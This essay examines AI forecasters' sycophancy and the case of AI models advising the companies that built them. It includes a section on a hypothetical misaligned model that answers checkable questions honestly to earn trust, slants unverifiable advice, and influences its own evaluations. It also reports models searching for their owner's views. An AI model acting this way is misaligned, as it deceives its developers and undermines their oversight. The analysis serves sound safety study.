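Forecasts may be especially vulnerable to anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models with little confidence in their answers remain open to anchoring even when they are accurate. A model has much less reason to be confident about ridership in year ten than about the capital of France.

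### Experiments that change only the user's opinion

A client's opinion can be real evidence, as the director's was for her analyst, so a model that moves toward it isn't necessarily being sycophantic. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separated sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence by asking for the same probability in three ways. One prompt gave no opinion, another said that a third person believed the outcome would happen, and the last had the user say "I believe" it would. The second and third prompts contain equally good evidence, so any difference between the model's answers to them comes from the opinion being the user's.

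The consultants gave the rail line a 20% chance of failure. The table shows how that forecast would change if the mayor of the smaller city said she believed the line would succeed, based on the average shifts that Atwell and colleagues measured.

| Model | Risk with nobody's opinion | Risk if a third person expects success | Risk if the mayor expects success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 18.7% | 17.7% |
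| Phi-4 | 20% | 17.2% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 20% | 21.3% | 12.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 16.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 20% | 20.7% | 7.3% |

The smaller city should build only if the risk is below 14.3%. With shifts of this size, three of the six models' forecasts would reverse the decision just because the mayor had said she was hopeful. GPT-4o mini's forecasts shift almost as much toward a stranger's opinion as toward the user's, which looks more like a tendency to accept any stated opinion than a tendency to please the user. The two Llama models' forecasts shift only toward the user's opinion.

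These were small models, and most were already old by late 2026. The averages also combine three tasks, only one of which was forecasting. In that task, the model predicted how a negotiation or an argument would end. In the other two, it judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. The table therefore shows how much a shift of this size would matter, but does not measure how AI systems forecast ridership.

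Shapira and colleagues tested newer models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. In one test the user suggested an answer different from the model's own, and half of these suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Opus 5 was less sycophantic partly because it was less likely to change its answer whoever made the suggestion. When the same suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, Opus 5 changed its answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

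In some runs, the researchers also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. If the models had been trying to please the user, this should have made them more willing to disagree, but it made little difference. They still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, as Atwell's models had. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mainly a failure to weigh evidence, in which models give too much weight to a user's unsupported claims.

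*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared models' answers to factual questions asked alone, with a correct opinion added, and with an incorrect opinion added. Claims of expertise or authority influenced the answers less than earlier research had suggested. Telling a chatbot "I'm the mayor" may therefore influence the forecast less than telling it "I think the line will succeed."

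Most of this evidence comes from questions whose answers people already know. Few experiments change only a client's opinion and measure the effect on the forecast of a real event. The correlation of 0.994 involves real forecasts and shows how closely a model can follow a market price in its prompt. But market prices are usually good forecasts, so a model that copies one won't necessarily copy the mayor's guess. These experiments also don't cover specialised systems like Cassi's, which generates its own search queries and combines several models. That process might weaken the effect of a client's remark or carry it into every search.

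### Whether people trust a machine's forecast

In experiments with simpler algorithms, people sometimes trusted the algorithm too little and sometimes trusted it more than expected. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it forecast, even if they had seen it beat a human. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave an algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

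The two results are compatible if people trust an algorithm until they see it make a mistake. That would be bad for AI forecasters that give probabilities, because even a perfectly calibrated one will seem wrong fairly often. Neither set of experiments used a system that could explain its reasoning or argue back, so the results may not apply to today's chatbots.

An Astral Codex Ten essay suggests that people will probably accept precise probabilities more readily from AI than from human forecasters, partly because science fiction has taught them to expect them from machines. People may also be slower to accuse a machine of bias. But the essay also gives a counterexample. Its writer asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause the writer's movement was spending heavily on. They answered 1% and 2.2%. The writer decided that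 the question was probably not one that AI systems are good at, then admitted to rejecting the forecasters the first time they really challenged the writer's worldview.

The excuse may well be correct, since nobody has scored AI systems on many questions like that one, but it would have been more convincing if the writer had given it before seeing the numbers. A client who makes such excuses only after seeing the forecasts will reject the unwelcome ones and show the welcome ones to other people, who may believe them because a machine produced them.

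### Asking until the answer is right

Clients rarely ask human superforecasters the same question twice, because a team may charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast that drew on 212 sources and took five minutes.

Suppose the mayor wants a forecast that puts the risk below 14%, and each independent run has a 20% chance of producing one. Five runs would cost $40 and give her a 67% chance of getting at least one such forecast (1 − 0.8⁵). Fourteen runs would cost $112 and raise that chance to about 96%.

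How far this misleads the council depends on what it knows about the other runs. Suppose the line is equally likely to be a good or a bad bet, and that a run puts the risk below 14% with probability 80% if the bet is good and 20% if it is bad. If the mayor asked only once, a favourable answer should raise the council's confidence in the line from 50% to 80%. If she asked five times and showed the council her favourite, the council has learned only that at least one of the five runs was favourable. This is almost certain for a good line but also happens 67% of the time for a bad one, so the council's confidence should rise only to 60%. If the council saw all five runs and only that one was favourable, its confidence should fall below 2%.

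Real runs are not fully independent, because they use the same model and tend to find the same articles. Five of them therefore provide less evidence than this calculation assumes, in either direction. Runs may also vary so little that a client who wants a much higher number cannot get it by repeating the question. Astral Codex Ten asked two companies' systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The systems gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave a range of 5% to 10%.

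Such a client would do better to change the question, which lets sycophancy and repeated asking reinforce each other. If the mayor raised her chance of a favourable answer from 20% to 35% per run by mentioning her hopes, she would have an 88% chance of getting at least one favourable answer in five runs.

### What clients can do about it

The simplest precaution is to leave the client's opinion out. A clerk with no stake in the line could write the question, start a new conversation so that the system can't draw on earlier ones, and ask for the chance of success in some runs and the chance of failure in others. The two averages should add up to about 100%. The clerk should still tell the system that the hospital has signed an agreement to move, if it is safe to share that, but leave out the 10% risk that the mayor infers from it.

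Telling the system not to defer is less reliable. When Shapira and colleagues added instructions against sycophancy, the models followed users less often but also made less use of information from trustworthy sources. Such a system might give the hospital agreement too little weight. Retraining can also have side effects. Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model to update its probabilities more consistently. In their main test, this removed about nine-tenths of the extra influence of the user's own opinion, but a third person's opinion, which had previously had almost no effect, now moved the model considerably. The mayor could therefore have regained much of her influence by attributing her opinion to her deputy.

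A fixed prompt prevents the client from adjusting the instructions to suit each question. Metaculus' *FutureEval* runs major models on one prompt across most of the platform's open questions, so each track record is for a specific model used with that prompt. A council could adopt a model and prompt with a good record and change only the question. It would still have to word the question carefully, since "Will the line succeed?" can be interpreted in many ways.

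Using several models helps if they make different mistakes, but not if their developers all trained them on human approval and they lean the same way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models from seven families agreed with users' incorrect opinions between 47% and 95% of the time. More models are not always better. In Metaculus's summer tournament, the team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots lost to them by 12 points per question. A client who can choose from many models can pick the most agreeable one, as lawyers can with expert witnesses, so the council should name its models before it sees any forecasts.

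Combining many runs of one model reduces random variation but not necessarily bias. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) assumes that each answer has a fixed chance of repeating the user's view. Suppose the honest forecast is 20%, the mayor says 5%, and a fifth of the answers repeat her figure. As she asks more times, the average approaches 17%, while the median stays at 20% because most answers are honest. But if her remark lowers every answer a little, the median will fall too.

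With a log of every run, the council could make the calculation that it can't make from the mayor's single printout. The log works better with a rule, set beforehand, that the council will make exactly five runs and use the median. The mayor would then need at least three favourable answers, which lowers her chance of success from 67% to 6%. Somebody other than the mayor has to keep the log. She could still experiment first on her own account to learn which wording works best, but that wouldn't help her much if the clerk writes the question.

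Because runs are cheap, a client can also measure sycophancy directly, with the comparison missing from Good Judgment's forecasts on the origins of COVID-19. A council could ask an AI system for the same forecast 20 times with its transport director's estimate in the prompt and 20 times without it, starting a new conversation each time. At $8 a run, this would cost $320. If the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain, the council would know roughly how much the director's estimate had shifted the forecast.

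## AI systems that advise the companies that built them

A council that notices its AI system deferring to the transport director can reword the question or switch to another system, but it usually can't retrain the one it has. When an AI developer asks its own model how dangerous the next model will be, or whether a rival is about to overtake the company, the client is also the company that trained the forecaster and can retrain it.

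A minister may control analysts' hiring, pay and dismissal, and whether their work is published. A developer likewise chooses which model to ask, can replace it, and decides whether anyone else sees the answer. Unlike a minister, the developer also trains the model's habits of judgement, writes the standing instructions given to the model before each question, and supplies most of the evidence, since outsiders rarely have the company's test results.

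In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and removed the instruction. Grok's users could get it to reveal its instructions, but nobody outside a company would normally see the instructions for an internal risk forecast.

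A developer can also get a flattering forecast without wanting one. Suppose it trains a model to stop alarming customers with far-fetched warnings about AI. The same training might lower the model's estimate of a real danger, and the staff who read that estimate would have no reason to connect it to the training.

### Whether models favour their developers

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written rules against AI models favoring the company that built them. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document on how its model Claude should behave, asks Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that its own conduct could do to the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when informing or advising people. Claude should assess Anthropic as candidly as it would anything else. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, includes raising OpenAI's revenue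 among the goals that its models must not adopt.

These rules state what the companies want but don't show whether the models follow them. The constitution says that Claude's agreement with it is weak evidence that Anthropic got it right, because Anthropic trained Claude on the document. The same caution would apply if Claude approved of Anthropic's safety plans.

Tests have found some bias. *DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and colleagues, tested models from five companies for manipulative habits and found that some promoted their own developer's products. In December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, a tool for testing model behaviour, and used it to measure how much models favour themselves when judging several options. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less of this bias when it reasoned for longer, mainly because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

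Grok provided a clearer case in July 2025, when users noticed that its latest version sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, had looked for the views of Musk or the company in order to match them, and xAI changed the model's instructions. Like Prendergast's analyst, the model had moved its answers towards a guess at the boss's views, without needing an order to agree.

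None of these tests required a model to make a forecast that could cost its developer money. Recommending its developer's chatbot and underestimating the chance that the developer's next product will cause a disaster are different failings, and a model could have either without the other.

Two developers could test for the second failing by exchanging questions. Suppose companies A and B plan similar releases, and each company's model is given the same evidence and estimates the chance of a serious accident from each release.

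| | Risk from A's release | Risk from B's release |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 10% | 16% |
| B's model | 14% | 12% |

Company A's model rates company B's release as 6 points riskier than A's, which could reflect bias or a real difference. But B's model rates B's release as 2 points safer, and a real difference can't explain this disagreement because both models judged the same two releases. If the models are equally biased, each favours its own developer by 4 points and B's release is 2 points riskier. The models could also disagree because each learned more about its own developer in training. To test this, the companies would have to remove names and identifying details and see whether the gap between the models' ratings closed.

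### What developers ask their models

Developers use their models for research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an Anthropic researcher as saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that AI assistance had led them to try far more. Staff polled informally in October estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The models mostly provide labour rather than advice, since people still choose most of the experiments.

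Some of the work comes closer to advice. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published in February 2026, Anthropic says it used the model to debug the tests that were measuring it. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer didn't intend, could influence its own evaluation this way. An intelligence chief would not let analysts grade their own estimates, but a developer short of time may accept a similar arrangement because its new model can do the work better than any available engineer.

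In one documented case, a developer also followed its model's suggestions, though on a minor matter. Before retiring Claude Sonnet 3.6 in 2025, Anthropic interviewed it about its preferences. The model asked for a standard interview process for later models and more support for users attached to a model being withdrawn. Anthropic wrote a standard procedure and published a support page. It had promised only to record such preferences, and these took little effort to grant.

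The public record contains no well-documented case of an AI developer asking its model about a catastrophic risk or a strategic choice and then following or rejecting the answer. Such advice may still be common, because a manager can ask a model about a launch date without leaving any trace outside the company.

### How Anthropic handled an outside assessment

The way developers treat unwelcome assessments by people offers an imperfect analogy. In 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speed-up. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much,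 and AI is a plausible cause.

In the public version of an August report on its models' risks, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. In it, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

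The public sentence may well have been true, but a client who reads that a figure is below the limit will usually imagine a comfortable margin. If the errors around an estimate of 1.97 were symmetrical, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be a little under 50%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would reduce that chance, but hardly to the level the public wording implied. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

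In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own findings. Part of the problem was a staff survey with a small sample and broad questions, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR much more access later in the year. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared internal data and let METR interview staff over about 11 weeks. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

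METR's team mostly concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The team subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the missing details were confidential and might help its competitors build AI faster. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. That analysis bears on whether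 the acceleration will continue, which is what a government would most want to know.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If the redacted pages describe what speeds up AI research, publishing them could speed it up everywhere, and the company's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect a commercial lead, and Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Either motive would explain the redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

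Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined on the company's behalf, repeating that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne's reply the same day, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee that won't publish it. Sharing the report with a committee that might leak it is still much less risky than publishing it, and Anthropic had already trusted METR. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing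 the investigation and accepted the redactions as a condition of it, suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full version.

White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with the assessment's conclusions. Cotra reports that in the week METR published the assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks the public evidence shows that the company had already crossed that threshold.

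Anthropic may also have partly welcomed the finding, since faster progress can attract investors even though it worries regulators. An assessment that its best-selling model was unsafe would better test the company's tolerance for unwelcome findings.

The developer also sets the terms on which outsiders work. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the August report. It redacted nothing, and METR's conclusions didn't change, but the reviewers had worked from the risk report alone and so had less confidential information to reveal. A developer can also turn evaluators down. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British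 safety institute for testing.

An AI adviser would be in a weaker position than METR. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic couldn't retrain METR's staff, and they could have withdrawn and told reporters why. A model has none of these protections unless its developer grants them, so the developer could discard an unwelcome answer without disclosing that it had done so.

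### Could a model persuade its developer to slow down?

Some writers hope that AI advice will make developers more careful. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, argues that AI labour could help people better evaluate the risks of AI and restrain its development where necessary. A model could read every internal test result, which no director has time to do, and it owns no company shares that could bias its advice. A company that markets its model as an expert would also find it hard to dismiss the model's warnings as uninformed.

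Advice from a company's own AI system could help most where developers are afraid to stop development while their rivals continue. If several companies' separately trained models all gave a high probability of disaster, each company would have some reason to think its rivals were getting the same warning. A warning from a company's own model is also harder to dismiss than one from a competitor's chief executive, which can look like a tactic.

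A model that agrees with its cautious developer may just be repeating the developer's views. Anthropic's chief executive has argued publicly for slowing AI development, and the company trains Claude on documents that describe its worries about AI. If Claude advised a slowdown, the advice might reflect the evidence or what Claude learned of Anthropic's views in training. The same advice would be more informative if it came from a model whose developer opposed slowing down.

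Believing a forecast also doesn't settle a developer's decision. A developer could believe a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe and carry on because it thinks the chance would be 15% if a less careful rival took the lead. To change the developer's mind, the model would have to forecast what would happen if the developer paused, and AI forecasters have done worse on conditional questions like that.

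### How well models judge safety research

Developers also have to decide which safety research to fund, and one benchmark provides direct evidence on how well models could advise them. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, was released in August 2026 and tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

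Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. The other models, from eight companies in all, scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly better than chance. Fable 5 needed a lot of reasoning to reach 60%, and scored 48% at low effort.

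Suppose a research director choosing between two proposals consults a human expert who is right 77% of the time and a model that is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The expert is right and the model wrong in 30.8% of cases (0.77 × 0.40), and the reverse is true in 13.8% (0.23 × 0.60). The expert is therefore right in 69% of their disagreements. The director should side with the expert whenever they disagree, so a single opinion from this model would never change the decision.

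The models failed partly for mundane reasons. Reversing the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs. A similar fault would occur if a developer's staff asked how to make a favourite plan work and the model didn't mention that another plan was better.

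"Right" here means agreeing with researchers, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which succeed. Anthropic explains in its summary of the work that human judgement has to stand in for the truth on questions this hard to verify. But the researchers often disagreed with each other. Before discussion and filtering, their preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time, and they had about six minutes to read and score each proposal, plus four to discuss it. The models may have poor judgement, or they may have different judgement on questions where the experts are also guessing. A separate benchmark of 1,099 real research proposals suggests poor judgement. Given ordinary instructions, 12 leading models wrongly approved an average of 74% of the proposals that reviewers had considered unsound. Harsher instructions reduced these approvals but made the models reject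 many more of the sound proposals.

### An adviser with aims of its own

A developer can average out or learn to discount errors that come from a model's poor judgement. But a misaligned model that understood its situation could put deliberate errors in its advice, for example to get its developer to skip a test or train its successor in a particular way.

Checking a model's forecasting record wouldn't necessarily reveal that it slants its advice. The developer might score 500 of its forecasts about experiments that finish within a week and find them excellent. But the model could gain trust by answering all of these honestly and slant only the few answers that nobody could check, such as whether its successor will remain safe once it is more capable. Human advisers can do the same, but they have rivals with other interests. Inside a developer, copies of one model may be writing the tests,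 summarising the results and advising on what they mean.

There is no public evidence that a model has steered its developer's strategy this way. The argument is a reason not to trust a model on hard questions just because it has answered easy ones well, especially when the hard questions are about the model itself.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Even a model that aims only for accuracy could steer its developer, because its forecast changes the outcome. It may not have to lie to do this, unlike the forecaster discussed earlier, who gained by lying about a project that would then never happen.

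Suppose a developer will slow down only if its model forecasts at least a 60% chance that rivals will slow down too. If the forecast meets that threshold, the developer slows down, the rivals notice, and the true chance that they follow is 70%. If the forecast is lower, the developer does not slow down and the true chance is 5%. Forecasts of 70% and 5% would therefore both be accurate.

Under the scoring rule used earlier, an accurate forecast of p earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.79 for the forecast of 70% and 0.95 for the forecast of 5%. A model trained to earn the highest score would predict a race and so help to cause one, and its calibration would look perfect afterwards. The rule rewards forecasts that bring about the more predictable outcome, whether or not that outcome is a race. If the rivals were 98% certain to follow, predicting a slowdown would earn 0.98, and the same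 incentive would favour restraint.

Sometimes the highest-scoring forecast is inaccurate even after people have reacted to it. Suppose a forecast that senior researchers will resign unsettles them, so that the true chance of resignations is 20% plus half the probability the model states. The only accurate forecast is 40%, which scores 0.76 on average. If the model says 0%, the true chance is 20% and the model scores 0.80 on average. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed that this is a general problem with proper scoring rules. For a yes-or-no event, if the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to an accurate one. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee this.

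Whether this applies to a real model depends on its training. A model trained on events that have already happened can't improve its score by influencing them, because nobody read its forecasts before they occurred. The incentive to influence events arises when a developer keeps training a model on the results of forecasts that the developer's managers read and acted on. Even then, the model would have to learn that influencing events improves its score. Hudson's small models seem to have learned this, but only in training designed to reward influence.

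Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, suggested a remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts that a developer is unusually well placed to use. The developer would occasionally seal the model's answer until after the event and train the model only on those sealed answers, because a forecast that nobody reads can't cause what it predicts. But the model would then learn to predict what happens when nobody reads its forecast, and the developer wants to know what will happen once it has read it. A company deciding whether to slow down would do better to ask what rivals will do if it slows down and, separately, what they will do if it doesn't, although it will only ever be able to check one of the answers.

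### Which protections carry over

A model's answers are easier to keep than an analyst's. A developer can log every question and answer, along with the instructions, the evidence supplied and the exact version of the model. If it also keeps the model itself, as Anthropic has promised to do for those it releases publicly, an auditor could ask the question again years later with one detail changed, which nobody can do with Helms or Westmoreland. The version matters because a developer that dislikes an answer could retrain the model and ask again. That would be equivalent to replacing the chair of the National Intelligence Council, but it would look like routine maintenance.

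Requiring written reasons for overrides is harder to apply here, because it is unclear what counts as advice when thousands of employees consult a model every day. A developer could instead list a few decisions in advance, such as whether to release a model or remove a safeguard, and put fixed questions to a fixed model before each one. The directors would record their own forecast beside the model's and explain any difference. Given the results of *TASTE*, they should often override the model. The record would show whether they applied the same reasons to answers they welcomed.

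The dispute over the factor of 2 suggests that thresholds for such decisions should be written as probabilities. If a rule applies when the central estimate reaches 2, people can argue over an estimate of 1.97. The rule could instead apply once the chance of exceeding 2 reaches, say, 20%. The company would then have to state that chance, and METR could have disputed the number rather than the wording.

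The other protections depend on outside access, since without it a developer can break a private rule without outsiders knowing. METR's assessment shows that such access is possible, but METR worked from records and interviews and, according to Brinsa, neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models. To check an AI adviser, outsiders would need to question the internal model themselves, using the evidence that the directors gave it. They would also need the right, which METR had, to reveal that the developer had withheld something. For a model's advice, this disclosure could be as simple as an annual count of formal questions, overrides and answers withheld from the auditor, which would reveal little that a rival could use.

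A developer could also consult other companies' models, which shouldn't be biased in its favour and might pick up what its own model misses. All these models could share blind spots, though, and every company's models did poorly on *TASTE*. A rival's model might also be biased against the developer, just as the developer's own is biased towards it. Confidentiality is a larger obstacle, because a company that won't show its evidence to a parliamentary committee won't upload it to a competitor. It could avoid this by downloading another developer's freely available model and running it on its own computers. The best such models are some months behind the leading ones, but the developer would have a second opinion from a forecaster it hadn't trained, as long as it didn't modify the model.
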